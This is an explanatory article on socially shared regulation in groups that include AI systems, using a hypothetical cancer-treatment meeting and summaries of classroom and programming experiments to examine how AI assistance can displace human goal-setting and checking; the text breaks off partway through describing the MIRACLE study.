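# Socially shared regulation in human-AI collaboration: how to keep AI assistance from displacing professional judgement

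## What is socially shared regulation, and how could an AI displace judgement?

Socially shared regulation is how the members of a group work together to set goals, plan, check their progress and adjust their approach. Educational psychologists developed the idea to explain why people placed in a group often fail to work together. It extends older research on how individual learners manage their own studying, and most of the evidence still comes from schools and universities.

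Groups at work also regulate themselves, as when doctors agree on a treatment or programmers on a design. Increasingly, an AI system takes part by proposing an answer or drafting the plan. Researchers developed the theory of socially shared regulation with groups of people in mind, so once an AI joins, someone has to ask which parts of the goal-setting and checking the people still do, and whether they would notice if they had stopped.

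### Self-regulation, co-regulation and shared regulation

"Regulation" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Researching socially shared regulation in learning*, a set of webinar slides (Järvelä, 2020), describes it as an intentional response to a difficulty in the task, and as more than coordination or communication. Two students who each write half of an essay have coordinated. They regulate when one of them notices that the halves contradict each other and the two decide what to do about it. Noticing the contradiction takes metacognition, which means knowing and judging one's own thinking, including how likely one is to be right. *Metacognition in collaborative learning* (Järvelä, Malmberg and colleagues, 2021) treats metacognition as the process that supports every form of regulation, in one person or in a group.

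In self-regulated learning, one person sets goals, chooses methods, monitors their progress and adjusts as they learn. A student can do this in the middle of group work, for example by thinking "I can't explain this step, so I'd better reread it before we go on." *Social Regulation of Learning* (Hampton, Glazer and colleagues, 2025), a primer for teachers, gives the example of a student who works out what they don't understand, raises it with the group, and then weighs the group's feedback and perhaps discards it.

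In co-regulation, one member guides or prompts another member's planning, checking or motivation. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, used "You seem stuck on this step" as an example when they sorted students' conversations by type. The help is meant to be temporary, after which the person who received it resumes regulating their own work. Bakhtiar and Hadwin (2020), in *Dynamic Interplay between Modes of Regulation During Motivationally Challenging Episodes in Collaboration*, add that a tool can start co-regulation as well as a person can, and that prompting can either support or thwart a group's own regulation. They also cite a distinction between directive prompting, which asks people to comply with an idea without much regard for their own view, and facilitative prompting, which takes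 account of how they are doing.

In socially shared regulation, a group negotiates its goals, plans, checks and changes of course together. In an example from the scheme by Zhang and colleagues, one student says "We're off track" and another answers "Yeah, we haven't answered the question." In *Leveraging CSCL technology to support and research shared task perceptions*, a doctoral dissertation on software for group learning, Miller (2015) points out that people can "share" knowledge by happening to believe the same thing, or by each holding a different piece of it. Neither is enough for shared regulation, which requires members to find out where their views differ and work out a joint view.

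The pronouns in the three sample lines ("I", "you" and "we") are a fair first guide to which form of regulation is happening, though a dominant colleague can easily say "we" and mean "you". The boundaries are also unclear in the research, where Hampton and colleagues warn that the components overlap and that researchers are still working towards consistent terms.

There is only limited evidence that groups do better when they share more of their regulation. Bakhtiar and Hadwin cite a 2015 review that found a tendency for groups to do worse when one member took the lead in regulating, but only a few of the reviewed studies had tested any link with performance. A separate study of pairs found equal amounts of shared regulation in strong and weak pairs. Bakhtiar and Hadwin think a group needs the form of regulation that fits the difficulty it faces. Shared regulation also depends on what each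 member contributes, because a group has little to negotiate if its members stop forming their own views. In one study they describe, groups whose members were better at managing their own thinking and motivation tended to be better at regulating jointly.

### The four phases in a hospital meeting

Allyson Hadwin, Sanna Järvelä and Mariel Miller divided shared regulation into four phases in a 2018 handbook chapter, building on Philip Winne and Hadwin's 1998 model for individual learners. Järvelä, Nguyen and Hadwin (2023), in *Human and artificial intelligence collaboration for socially shared regulation in learning*, restate the phases and stress that the sequence is loose, since groups go back and start again.

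Suppose a surgeon, an oncologist and a radiologist meet to choose a treatment for a 78-year-old man with a tumour low in the bowel. An operation gives him the better chance of a long life but would leave him with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Radiotherapy with chemotherapy might spare him the stoma, but with a higher risk of the cancer coming back. An AI system has processed his scans and records, and its recommendation of surgery is on the screen when they sit down.

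**Shared understanding of the task.** The group must first agree on its task. Miller separates explicit information about a task, such as its stated requirements, from implicit information about its larger purpose, which people usually have to infer. The specialists' explicit task is to choose a treatment before the meeting ends, but implicitly they must choose for a man who has told his family doctor that he dreads depending on others. The surgeon may have come to decide whether he is fit for an operation, and the oncologist to decide what he could bear to live with. Unless they notice this difference, they will work at cross-purposes, even if each does their own part well. The AI's recommendation on the screen could also lead them to treat the task as deciding whether anyone objects to surgery.

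**Shared goals and plans.** Next the group negotiates its goal, what would count as good enough, and how to get there. The three might agree that they want the man to live as long as possible while still able to look after himself at home, and that they need an estimate of how he would recover from an operation before they can decide. These agreements set the standards by which they will later judge any option, including the AI's.

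**Coordinated work.** The radiologist examines the scan, the surgeon estimates the risk of operating, and the oncologist considers how much chemotherapy a man of 78 can take. Miller follows earlier researchers in using "cooperation" for a division of labour in which members work alongside one another and combine their results at the end. In collaboration, each member's work affects the others'. What the radiologist sees changes which operation the surgeon thinks is possible, and that changes what the oncologist compares chemotherapy with. The group also has to manage tempers and tiredness, which the theory counts as part of the work.

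**Adaptation.** When something doesn't fit, the group changes course. Miller distinguishes small-scale adaptation, within the current task, from large-scale adaptation, which makes future tasks go better. If the radiologist finds the tumour lower than the AI's summary indicated, and the specialists reconsider whether surgery serves their goal, the change is small-scale. If they decide to circulate the family doctor's letter before every meeting from next week, it is large-scale.

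Monitoring runs through all four phases, and Miller adopts Winne and Hadwin's account of how it works. In every phase, people start from conditions, such as what they know, how much time they have and what is in front of them. They carry out operations on the information, such as explaining, questioning or combining. These operations yield a product, such as a plan, which people compare with their standards. If the fit is poor, they can rework the product or revise the standards. The products of one phase become conditions of the next, so an early recommendation can affect later phases. If a recommendation is on the screen before the specialists have agreed on the task, it is a condition of the first phase, and any effect it has on how they understand the task carries into their goals.

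Researchers use "trigger" to mean an event that invites a group to regulate, such as confusion or disagreement. The radiologist's finding is one. Hampton and colleagues observe that regulation becomes visible mainly at such moments, because it blends into the work when a group is working well. This makes a quiet meeting hard to interpret. Three specialists who nod at the recommendation may each have reached it independently, or they may each have accepted it without judging it themselves. Drawing on work by Armin Weinberger and Frank Fischer, Miller makes the related point that quick consensus can consist of simply accepting someone else's idea, and need not mean that the group has come to share any knowledge.

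### The answer, the checking and the aim

Professional judgement is a decision by a trained, accountable person about a particular case that rules alone do not settle. The 78-year-old man needs it because a guideline can list both surgery and radiotherapy as acceptable treatments and still leave open which suits him. Someone has to weigh his chance of survival against living with a stoma, and answer for the choice.

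When an AI takes part in such a decision, it can take over one or more of three things.

One thing the AI can supply is the answer, here a proposed treatment, which the specialists then test against the scan and what the patient wants. Taken alone, this is fairly ordinary, since hospitals already rely on laboratory results that nobody at the meeting recalculates.

An AI could also displace the checking of an answer. The specialists might do the reasoning and reach a decision themselves, then run the software to catch mistakes. If it flags none, they stop looking, and so give up the monitoring.

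The last is the choice of goal, and it is the easiest to lose without noticing. The specialists could read every image themselves, argue for an hour and recalculate the predictions, and still look for the treatment with the highest five-year survival because that is the number the software reports. They would be doing so without having decided that five-year survival mattered more than living without a stoma.

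Miller calls the three the product, the evaluation and the standard. The other two depend on the standard, because people who check work against a standard they didn't choose will catch only the errors it covers, however carefully they check. A team that keeps control of the standard can safely accept many answers from an AI.

Some researchers regard checking and setting the aim as work for people. Järvelä, Nguyen and Hadwin list setting goals and monitoring oneself and others among the "very human" capabilities that people should strengthen as AI assists with routine processes. In the lecture slides *Adaptive learners in the age of AI*, Järvelä (2024) goes further and includes metacognitive ability among the things that machines do not have. But even if a system lacks this ability, it can produce text that takes the place of a plan or a check. The software agent in the experiment by Zhang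 and colleagues, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, generated summaries of students' discussions and questions for them such as "How would you like to move forward from here?" People hand the checking over to an AI simply by accepting its output in place of their own.

Now suppose the meeting lasts four minutes. The surgeon reads out the recommendation. The radiologist glances at the AI's annotated scan and sees nothing to object to. The oncologist notes the AI's confidence figure of 93 per cent and its confirmation that the plan fits the guideline, and the surgeon signs. The AI has supplied both the answer and the checking, since the confidence figure and the confirmation are outputs of the system the specialists were supposed to check. The software's developers set the aim when they ranked treatments by predicted survival. The team has completed all the formal steps, and the surgeon is as accountable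 for the result as before.

The signature remains because it is a single act at the end, which a hospital can require and file. Forming a view of the case happens earlier, through thought and discussion that leave little on paper, and a specialist can sign without doing it. Working in a group may make this step easier to skip, because each specialist can assume that one of the others has looked properly. The outcome does not show that the step was skipped either, since three specialists who had argued for half an hour might also have chosen surgery.

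Displacement occurs when people still sign the decision but no longer form their own view of the goal, the case or the AI's answer. The term describes how a decision was made, so a displaced decision can be correct, and often will be if the AI is good. The problem arises when the recommendation is wrong for a patient, or right by a standard the patient doesn't hold, because nobody involved is then in a position to find out.

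People can also hand over part of the steering on purpose. In hybrid regulation, people and an AI divide the monitoring and steering of the work, and Järvelä, Nguyen and Hadwin propose one such model for learning. People usually hope such arrangements will achieve complementarity, meaning that people and AI together do better than either does alone. Three specialists who only pass on the AI's recommendation can't achieve this, because their joint result is the AI's result. Finding out what people can still do themselves requires looking at their unassisted performance, which is how well they do the task without the AI.

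Automation bias is a lapse within a single decision in which a person accepts a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite evidence that should have raised doubt. For example, a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan but dismisses it because the software has not marked it.

Over months and years, relying on AI can also lead to deskilling, the loss of an existing skill through disuse, or never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) discusses both dangers for doctors in training, and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025), a review, calls never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". The surgeon in the four-minute meeting could in principle recover the habit of weighing such cases. A junior doctor may sit through a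 hundred such meetings and never form that habit, because the AI's recommendation always appears before the doctor has to propose a treatment.

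## How can goal-setting and monitoring be divided between people and an AI?

In the four-minute meeting, the AI supplied a treatment and reassurance about it. Researchers who study group learning have mostly wanted AI to follow how a group is working and help its members notice when something has gone wrong, while the members do the task themselves. A hospital could buy one system that both proposes treatments and monitors the group's work, but it would have to decide separately how much of each job to hand over.

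Two models describe how people and software might divide regulation between them. One follows a single difficulty from when it arises until the group has dealt with it. The other defines levels of software control, so that a teacher or designer can return control to the learner over time.

### From a trigger to a response

Järvelä and colleagues' model of human-AI shared regulation in learning (HASRL) starts with a trigger, which may come from within a group member, such as boredom, or from outside, such as a change in the assignment. The trigger produces signals in what members say, what they do and how their bodies react. For example, they may fall silent, look away from the screen or have a faster heartbeat. Software uses these signals to detect that the group may need to regulate its learning.

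The group then responds, well or badly, or doesn't respond. Its response leaves traces too, such as the order in which people spoke and whether anyone proposed a new plan, and the software uses these to diagnose how the group is coping. It can then act, for example by prompting members to compare what they think the task is. Finally, people and the system both observe the result. People reflect on how they handled the difficulty and so get better at handling the next one, while the system adjusts its models. Järvelä and colleagues took the sequence "detect, diagnose, act" from Inge Molenaar, an educational researcher in the Netherlands, and added the learning step because people might otherwise come to rely on the system.

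The same paper reports an experiment on the early steps. Eighty-two high-school students, working in threes, designed a healthy smoothie while cameras, microphones and body sensors recorded them. The researchers planted two kinds of trigger: a customer who turned out to be allergic to dairy products and latex protein, and an angry customer who told the group to hurry up. They did this because triggers had proved hard to locate from bodily signals alone. One student's skin conductance (a measure of sweating, and so of arousal) rose slightly after news of the allergy and surged after the first angry interruption.

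The example involves only one student, but it shows a difficulty for any such detector. The allergy was a better reason to rethink the recipe than the shouting, but the shouting produced a stronger signal. In the experiment, the AI only transcribed speech and labelled facial expressions for the researchers, so the study did not test whether prompts would have helped the students.

Later work develops parts of the model. Nguyen, Ilesanmi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Intelligence in Academic Writing*, used it to study 21 graduate students writing a short essay with chatbots, but traced only the students' actions, not the AI's. *What Can Student-AI Dialogues Tell Us About Students' Self-Regulated Learning?* (2026) adapts it to chat logs, treating some patterns as signs of good regulation and others as warnings of a breakdown. *Using Large Language Models to Detect Socially Shared Regulation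 of Collaborative Learning* (2026) addresses the detecting step, using students' dialogue and logged actions as signals.

Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?*, tested a system that monitored pairs of programmers as they looked for bugs and intervened when it detected a problem. It tracked both partners' eyes to measure how much they were looking at the same code, and used their pupils to measure how closely their mental effort matched. When a measure moved more than two standard deviations from the partners' resting baseline, the system showed each partner where the other was looking, suggested that they talk, or gave a hint about the bug. Among 120 pairs, those who received support based on both measures fixed the most bugs in the least time, and those without support did worst. In a second experiment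 with 26 pairs, the system predicted trouble 30 seconds ahead, and pairs again fixed more bugs with it than without it.

These results don't show that the pairs worked together better. In the first experiment, pairs whose support depended only on mental effort received only hints about the bug, and they outperformed the pairs who got help with looking and talking. In the second, the system's most frequent intervention was switching on GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, which suggests code, so a signal about the pair's teamwork often led to help with the answer. A fairer comparison would give the control pairs as many hints at random moments. Golrang and Sharma also note that effective pairs alternate between looking together and looking apart, so a low score for shared attention may only mean that two people have sensibly split up the code.

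### Four levels of control

Molenaar's model came out of work on school software. Many children in the Netherlands practise arithmetic and spelling on tablets, using a program that picks each exercise based on how the child has done so far. Because the program chooses suitable exercises, the child never has to ask "Did I understand that?" or "What should I practise next?" According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, most such programs take control and monitoring away from learners. Molenaar proposed gradually returning both to pupils aged 10 to 14, and called the arrangement hybrid human-AI regulation.

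*FLoRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper Molenaar co-wrote about a platform for supporting learners, includes a table of her four levels. The arithmetic examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | Who monitors | Who acts | In an arithmetic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | The AI | The AI, extensively, and people know that it does | The program picks every exercise and tells the child so |
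| Co-regulation | The AI, and people understand how | The AI, in small steps that people understand | The program picks, and the child can see how it chose |
| Shared regulation | The AI, and people understand how | People, with suggestions from the AI | The program suggests harder problems, and the child sets the difficulty |
| Self-regulation | People | People | The child checks the work and decides what to practise |

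"Co-regulation" and "shared regulation" refer here to how much control a learner has over the software, and despite its name, neither requires a group or negotiation. The order in which people take back tasks from the AI matters more than the names. At the shared-regulation level, people take every action but the AI still does the monitoring. People do the monitoring themselves only at the self-regulation level, so a team could make all its own decisions for years and still depend on software to flag when a decision is needed.

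Someone also has to choose the level. Molenaar's team plans to have an algorithm do it, with self-regulation as the destination. Li and colleagues describe the same gradual return of control but also name fully autonomous AI regulation as their platform's ultimate goal, in which the system would adjust its support to each learner's progress. On that plan the AI would keep control of when to let go. (A separate scale, in OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), has six levels and describes how far personalised teaching runs automatically.)

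Both models belong to a research programme called hybrid intelligence, which aims for people and AI to complement each other. Nguyen (2025), in *Human-AI Shared Regulation for Hybrid Intelligence in Learning and Teaching*, classifies arrangements by the role people play. A human "in the loop" is needed for a decision, a human "over the loop" watches the system run and steps in when necessary, and with humans "out of the loop" the system runs by itself. Nguyen would accept the last arrangement for processes that pose no risk to human development. In a keynote on the programme at the University of Oulu in Finland, Järvelä (2024) proposed four steps, which are to use data to understand shared regulation, use AI to make the data meaningful, help learners and AI to collaborate, and make learners more adaptive.

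The programme has two aims that can conflict. Complementarity calls for the best joint result, which may mean letting the AI do whatever it does better. But Nguyen also reports the view that people should keep the skills to do the task without the technology. To keep those skills, they may have to do some things themselves that the AI would do better. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes five levels of teamwork between teachers and AI, but notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of the conditions that produce complementarity.

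### The two models in the hospital meeting

Neither model was designed for doctors, so applying them to the specialists choosing a treatment for the 78-year-old man takes some guesswork. The table assumes that the software can both read his scans and follow the specialists' conversation, and that the specialists want to set the goal and do the final check themselves.

| Phase | What the AI may do | What stays with the specialists |
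|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of the task | Point out that the surgeon is discussing his fitness for an operation and the oncologist what he could bear to live with | Settling what they are there to decide, before they see a recommendation |
| Shared goals and plans | List the outcomes it can predict, such as five-year survival, and those it can't, such as how he would cope with a stoma | Choosing the goal and what would count as good enough |
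| Coordinated work | Measure the tumour, estimate risks, and remind them of a check they agreed on and haven't done | Reading the scan, questioning the estimates and each other |
| Adaptation | Flag that the radiologist's finding conflicts with its own summary | Looking for what the software missed, and deciding whether to change course |

Most of this work falls at Molenaar's shared-regulation level, since the AI monitors and suggests while the specialists act. Choosing the goal belongs at the self-regulation level, because the goal sets the standard for the rest of the work. The AI could do almost all of the tumour measurement, as long as someone checks its measurements against the scan.

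The last step of HASRL, in which people and AI observe the result, fits the meeting less well. A pupil can find out within seconds whether a sum is right, but the specialists may wait five years to learn whether the cancer has come back, and they will never learn how this man would have fared with the other treatment. Neither they nor the software can learn much from a single outcome, so they would have to look for mistakes in how they reached the decision.

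### Can an AI share regulation, or only support it?

Researchers disagree about whether the AI in these models belongs to the group. Nguyen describes shared regulation as distributed among group members, "including AI systems". The practical case for this view is that an AI can do things that would count as taking part if a human colleague did them. It can draw attention to a quiet member, suggest a plan and revise it when someone objects. Some systems also adjust their own behaviour in response to feedback, which Nguyen regards as a form of self-regulation.

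Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning*, instead treat the AI as "bounded support". The students do the regulating, and the AI is restricted to moves that should strengthen it. According to *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* (2026), regulation is shared, rather than co-regulation, to the extent that it emerges from exchanges in which members build on one another's contributions. Shared regulation also involves beliefs and knowledge that the members hold together. An AI can clearly take part in the exchanges, but it is much less clear whether it can hold a belief together with anyone. Zhang and colleagues chose the more modest label "hybrid co-regulation" for what they saw when an agent joined groups of students.

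A further objection is that an AI has no stake in the outcome and can't answer for it. When the oncologist persuades the surgeon to drop an operation, the surgeon gives up the option she preferred and has to justify agreeing if the patient suffers. An AI that outputs "I agree" gives up nothing and takes on no responsibility. But a stake can't be what makes someone a member of a group, because then a bored student who doesn't care about the grade could never share in regulating a project, and a locum doctor who leaves on Friday would barely count. Accountability is a better way to distinguish people from an AI, at least in professional work. The patient can complain about the surgeon, and a court can question her. They might pursue the company that made the software, but the software itself can't be answerable to them.

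Much of this dispute is about words, since both camps accept that an AI's output can change how people regulate. What a team calls the AI matters in practice when members count how many of them agree. If the specialists think of the AI as a fourth colleague, its recommendation of surgery and its confirmation that surgery fits the guideline may feel like two reasons for confidence, though both come from the same system. "Support" is the safer description for professional teams, even where the AI does much of the monitoring.

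### If the AI notices every problem, do people stop noticing?

Järvelä and colleagues warn that, under their own model, people may do better at the immediate task but lose the ability to monitor themselves if software reliably detects triggers and recommends what to do. Noticing problems takes practice, and a group that waits for alerts practises only how to react to them. Li and colleagues similarly criticise existing adaptive tools, many of which take such decisions away from students without the students' knowledge.

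But a group that never notices it is off track gets no practice either, and Li and colleagues add that learners left alone often underuse good strategies. An alert could teach people what to look for, particularly if they review afterwards what they missed.

The experiments by Golrang and Sharma can't show whether support weakens pairs' ability to spot their own breakdowns, because they counted bugs and didn't measure that ability. The closest evidence comes from their second experiment, which balanced the order of the tasks so that some pairs had support first and then worked without it. The order made no detectable difference to how many bugs they fixed. With 26 pairs and such a short exposure, that is weak evidence that the support did no harm. Nguyen places triggers on a timescale of seconds, whereas people's beliefs about their ability to regulate change over months or years. A laboratory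 session would probably miss a slow loss or gain of skill.

### Has anyone tested whether support can fade?

The usual reply to this worry is that support should fade as people improve. Nguyen recommends that systems gradually transfer responsibility to people, and Molenaar's levels exist for that purpose. The idea comes from research on scaffolding, which is temporary help with something a learner can't yet do alone. The learning scientist Roy Pea argued that withdrawing the help is central to scaffolding, and *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), about a training tool for adults at work, draws on his argument. If the help is never withdrawn, people may do well only because they have it.

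Knowing when to withdraw support from a learner is hard. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls this the "fading" problem and notes that human teachers face it too. Generative AI makes it worse because its support is spread throughout a conversation that adapts to the learner, so there is no obvious part to remove.

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, tested one solution. They gave 131 adult learners three short Python tasks, such as a bus-fare calculator, each with a different AI tutor. One tutor wrote code whenever the learner asked for it. Another only asked questions until the learner gave up or had gone through a set number of rounds. The third adjusted how much help it gave. To make this possible, Hou and colleagues listed in advance the decisions each program required, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount.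 When a learner was stuck on one of these, the tutor named the decision and pointed to where the answer might lie. If that didn't work, it gave a specific hint, then worked through a smaller problem of the same kind, and only then supplied its own answer to that one decision. As soon as the learner used the help, the tutor returned to the lightest level.

The fading tutor required as much thought about decisions as the question-only tutor and frustrated learners less. It gave the full answer in about one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. But learners often didn't answer its questions, which left the software with poor evidence of whether they needed less help. When a reply didn't make this clear, the system could count it as progress because it was long enough. Fading worked when the learner's message at least addressed the decision, even if only shallowly.

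The help faded within a single task, and the full sequence could return at the next difficulty. Hou and colleagues did not treat task performance as an outcome, so the comparison doesn't show who became a better programmer. Even the lightest level of help named the decision, so learners who had overlooked it did not have to find it themselves. Finding such decisions is the skill at issue in the dispute over triggers.

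Fading from one of Molenaar's levels to the next was still untested, according to her project's progress report for the period to July 2025 (CORDIS, *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation*). Her team had tried the co-regulation level, at which pupils could see how the program chose their problems. Pupils attempted more problems and got more of them right, but the effects on learning were "not yet conclusive". The team was still studying the shared-regulation level and had yet to design the self-regulation level or the algorithm that would choose each pupil's level. *LearnAdapt Praxis* avoids the question of timing by changing the available help at one fixed point, when the learner begins an independent attempt. It presents this as a design choice and does not claim to have validated a method of fading.

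People can also refuse to let support fade. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off the restrictions on an AI tutor once they were given a control to do so. At work, fading support may also be unsafe. A pupil who loses support too early gets some sums wrong, but if a hospital turned off its alerts to give specialists practice, patients could be harmed by whatever the specialists missed. The hospital could instead delay each alert until the specialists have looked for themselves, which might give them practice while keeping the check for the patient.

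## What happens to a group's shared regulation when an AI joins it?

Unlike an alert, which interrupts a group and then stops, a conversational agent stays in the discussion and takes turns with everyone else, so it can change how members talk to one another even if nobody asks it for help. Members might leave it to the agent to keep the discussion on track, or they might argue more because it keeps prompting them for reasons. Researchers have begun to record what groups do when an agent is present, mostly in short studies with students.

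### An agent that only asks questions

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They randomly assigned 71 university students to work with or without an AI, then formed them into 23 groups of three and one pair. Each group did two tasks. In one, the group had to agree on one of several responses to a case of academic misconduct and justify it. In the other, it planned a shopping trip within constraints, such as getting frozen food back within 40 minutes.

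The researchers designed the agent not to work on the tasks itself. It asked students to explain an answer or give an example, asked whether a claim always held, invited others to speak, summarised the discussion and asked what the group wanted to do next. It was much more restrained than the AI in the hospital meeting, which had a treatment on the screen before anyone spoke. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an AI helps steer the work but leaves the answer to people.

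The researchers excluded the agent's turns and analysed only what the students wrote. They divided each discussion into episodes, each devoted to a single regulatory issue, such as which case to discuss first. Two trained coders classified each episode as co-regulation, shared regulation or a mixture, and they agreed closely. Zhang and colleagues call the mixtures "hybrid", but both parts come from people.

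In the average group without an AI, 94 per cent of episodes were purely shared and 6 per cent were mixed. With the AI, 8.3 per cent were purely shared, 85 per cent were mixed, and 6.6 per cent were co-regulation alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, even with only 24 groups.

### Did the AI replace shared regulation?

Counting both purely shared and mixed episodes, students regulated jointly in about 93 per cent of episodes with the AI and in all of them without it. The fall from 94 to 8.3 per cent is in purely shared episodes alone, so it does not mean that the AI crowded shared regulation out. The coders also recorded which of seven processes occurred in each episode, and these records show where the change came from.

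| What the students did | Episodes with AI | Episodes without AI | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encouraged or reassured another | 84% | 0% | Yes |
| One told another what strategy to use | 81% | 6% | Yes |
| One pointed out that another was stuck | 31% | 18% | Yes |
| They managed the group's mood together | 84% | 13% | Yes |
| They negotiated a strategy together | 83% | 82% | No |
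| They agreed on a change of course | 82% | 78% | No |
| They discussed an obstacle facing the group | 28% | 39% | No |

Students negotiated strategy in almost exactly the same share of episodes with or without an AI in the group, so shared regulation was not replaced. Students working with an AI also directed and encouraged one another individually, which the groups without an AI hardly ever did.

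The last row might still worry a hospital. Students with the AI were somewhat less likely to notice together that the group had a problem, and somewhat more likely to notice that one member did. With so few groups, the drop from 39 to 28 per cent could easily be due to chance. If a larger study confirmed the drop, it would mean some of the group's joint monitoring had turned into individuals monitoring each other.

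Part of the shift may also come from how the coders divided the conversations into episodes. According to the table, an average episode contained 4.7 of the seven processes with the AI and 2.4 without it. Longer episodes have room for more processes, so they are more likely to count as mixed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many episodes each group had or how long they ran, so readers can't check whether the AI's presence simply led to longer ones. They also coded each turn separately, by whether the student was doing things such as explaining, planning, checking progress or encouraging the others, and found no reliable difference between the conditions for any type of turn. A few supportive remarks in each long episode would be enough to produce the 84 per cent in the first row, even if the share of supportive turns barely changed.

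The boundary between "shared" and "mixed" is also blurry. Pointing out that someone else is stuck counts as individual guidance. Among episodes without the AI, 18 per cent included such a remark, but only 6 per cent were classed as containing any individual guidance. The coders must therefore have treated some episodes as purely shared despite such a remark.

The agent's role was only to ask questions, but it thanked people by name and asked who else wanted to speak. Students may have picked up this manner and so begun to direct and encourage each other, though this is a guess. Zhang and Lin, describing the same experiment in a plan for a larger project, mention that the groups without an AI used Microsoft Teams while the others used a purpose-built platform for group learning, so some of the apparent effect of the AI could be due to the platform. The discussions analysed were also text only,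 and many of the students were writing in their second language.

Zhang and colleagues report no results for the tasks themselves. Zhang and Lin found that groups with and without the AI performed equally well, so the changes in regulation came with no measurable gain or loss in performance. Among the groups with the AI, only the high performers showed a coherent pattern in which an obstacle led the students to plan and then to monitor how the plan was going. This doesn't show that the pattern caused the better results, since able groups might be better at both regulation and the task. It does suggest that what people do after noticing an obstacle is more informative than how much they regulate overall.

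### When does agreement count as shared regulation?

The 94 per cent for groups without an AI is surprisingly high. Vuorenmaa, Järvelä and colleagues found almost the reverse proportions in *Sequential Patterns in Social Interaction States for Regulation in Collaborative Learning*. They filmed 92 Finnish pupils aged 13 and 14 doing physics in 29 groups without an AI, over five 90-minute sessions. In 175 hours of video, which they analysed in 30-second segments, they found 397 instances of co-regulation and only 119 of shared regulation.

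Younger pupils, a longer project and face-to-face talk may explain some of the gap. But the two teams also use different rules for what counts as shared regulation. The scheme Zhang and colleagues use counts an exchange as shared when one student proposes "Let's change our method" and another answers "Okay, let's do that". Vuorenmaa and colleagues give an almost identical example, in which a pupil suggests starting another task and a classmate replies "Yes, let's do that!" They count it as co-regulation, because the reply adds nothing to the strategy. They count regulation as shared only if at least two members negotiate. The group must also face an obstacle and change what it is doing, unless the issue is emotions or motivation.

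The stricter rule is better for anyone worried about displacement. Suppose the surgeon says "Let's go with the recommendation" and the other two specialists say "Okay, let's do that." The looser rule counts this as regulating together, while the stricter one counts it as the surgeon steering and the others following, which is a fairer description of a four-minute meeting. The equal rates of strategic negotiation with and without the AI are also less reassuring than they seem, because some of that negotiation may have been simple agreement in both conditions.

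Coding each turn separately captures more detail. In *Deliberative Interactions for Socially Shared Regulation in Collaborative Learning*, Dang, Nguyen and Järvelä (2024) analysed 2,125 turns from ten groups of three Finnish secondary students working on a smoothie task like the one set by Järvelä and colleagues. They coded each turn once for the type of thinking and once for the move the student was making, such as defining the problem, proposing options or trying out an idea. Zhang and colleagues adapted their turn-by-turn categories from this work.

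The students' work followed two patterns. In one, they discussed what they knew, agreed on a strategy and carried it out. In the other, they tried an idea, saw that it wasn't working and tried another. The trial-and-error stretches contained more metacognitive talk (43 per cent of turns, against 32 per cent in the planned stretches), but students set a strategy only 8 times in them, compared with 32 times in the planned ones. They often monitored their work but did little with what they noticed. Most groups kept to one pattern even when things went wrong.

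An AI that gets people to say "this isn't working" more often would therefore increase monitoring without necessarily improving how the group regulates. Dang and colleagues also found that the two patterns looked much alike when they examined only the type of thinking, and differed clearly only when they looked at the moves. Zhang and colleagues' experiment found no difference between turns with and without the AI, but that result could hide a difference of this sort in either direction.

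Researchers can also measure shared regulation without relying on what people say. *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* infers it in pairs of programmers from how closely their gaze and mental effort match. Pairs spent more time closely matched on both when feedback was based on a forecast of trouble than when it came after the match had weakened. The paper interprets this as the system helping the pair to regulate without dictating how. A polite "okay" can't inflate this measure, but it can still be high when two programmers concentrate on the same line of suggested code and both accept it without checking whether it is right.

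### Agents that step in when a group struggles

*MAI* (Edwards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that uses rules to decide when to prompt a group, without being asked, to make members more aware of their own thinking. In a study published in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*, people behind the scenes played the AI (the "Wizard of Oz" method) while 52 trainee teachers worked in groups.

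Downes (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a commentary on the MAI study, sums up the result as "It didn't work" and quotes the study's conclusion that principles drawn from theory were "insufficient in real-world contexts". Zhang and colleagues say the study found limited evidence of better regulation because it measured linguistic alignment, which is how far speakers come to use similar language. This explanation has some merit, since a group can monitor its work well while its members use different words. But their own experiment, which used other measures, found a different mix of regulation without showing that it was better, so it gives no reason to think MAI improved regulation in ways the original study missed.

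Because people played the AI, poor speech recognition or a weak language model is unlikely to explain the failure. A more likely cause is the choice of what to say and when. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *MIRACLE*, suspect that MAI offered too few kinds of support. They built a system with several agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, and added a coordinator so that children wouldn't have to work out which agent to ask. When a child addresses the coordinator in the group's chatroom, it passes the request to an agent for planning, monitoring, reflection or knowledge. A separate agent checks the chat and a shared whiteboard for signs of trouble, such as frustration or a child who has stopped contributing, and flashes a lightbulb icon when it has a suggestion.

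Ninety fifth-graders in southern China, aged 10 and 11, took part in a test of MIRACLE. One class of 42 used it, and another class of 48 used the same chatroom and whiteboard with a general GPT assistant that answered only when a child called on it. The children spent two hours in groups of four to six, designing a gift and planning how to make it. Before and after the task, they filled in a questionnaire about regulation in their groups.

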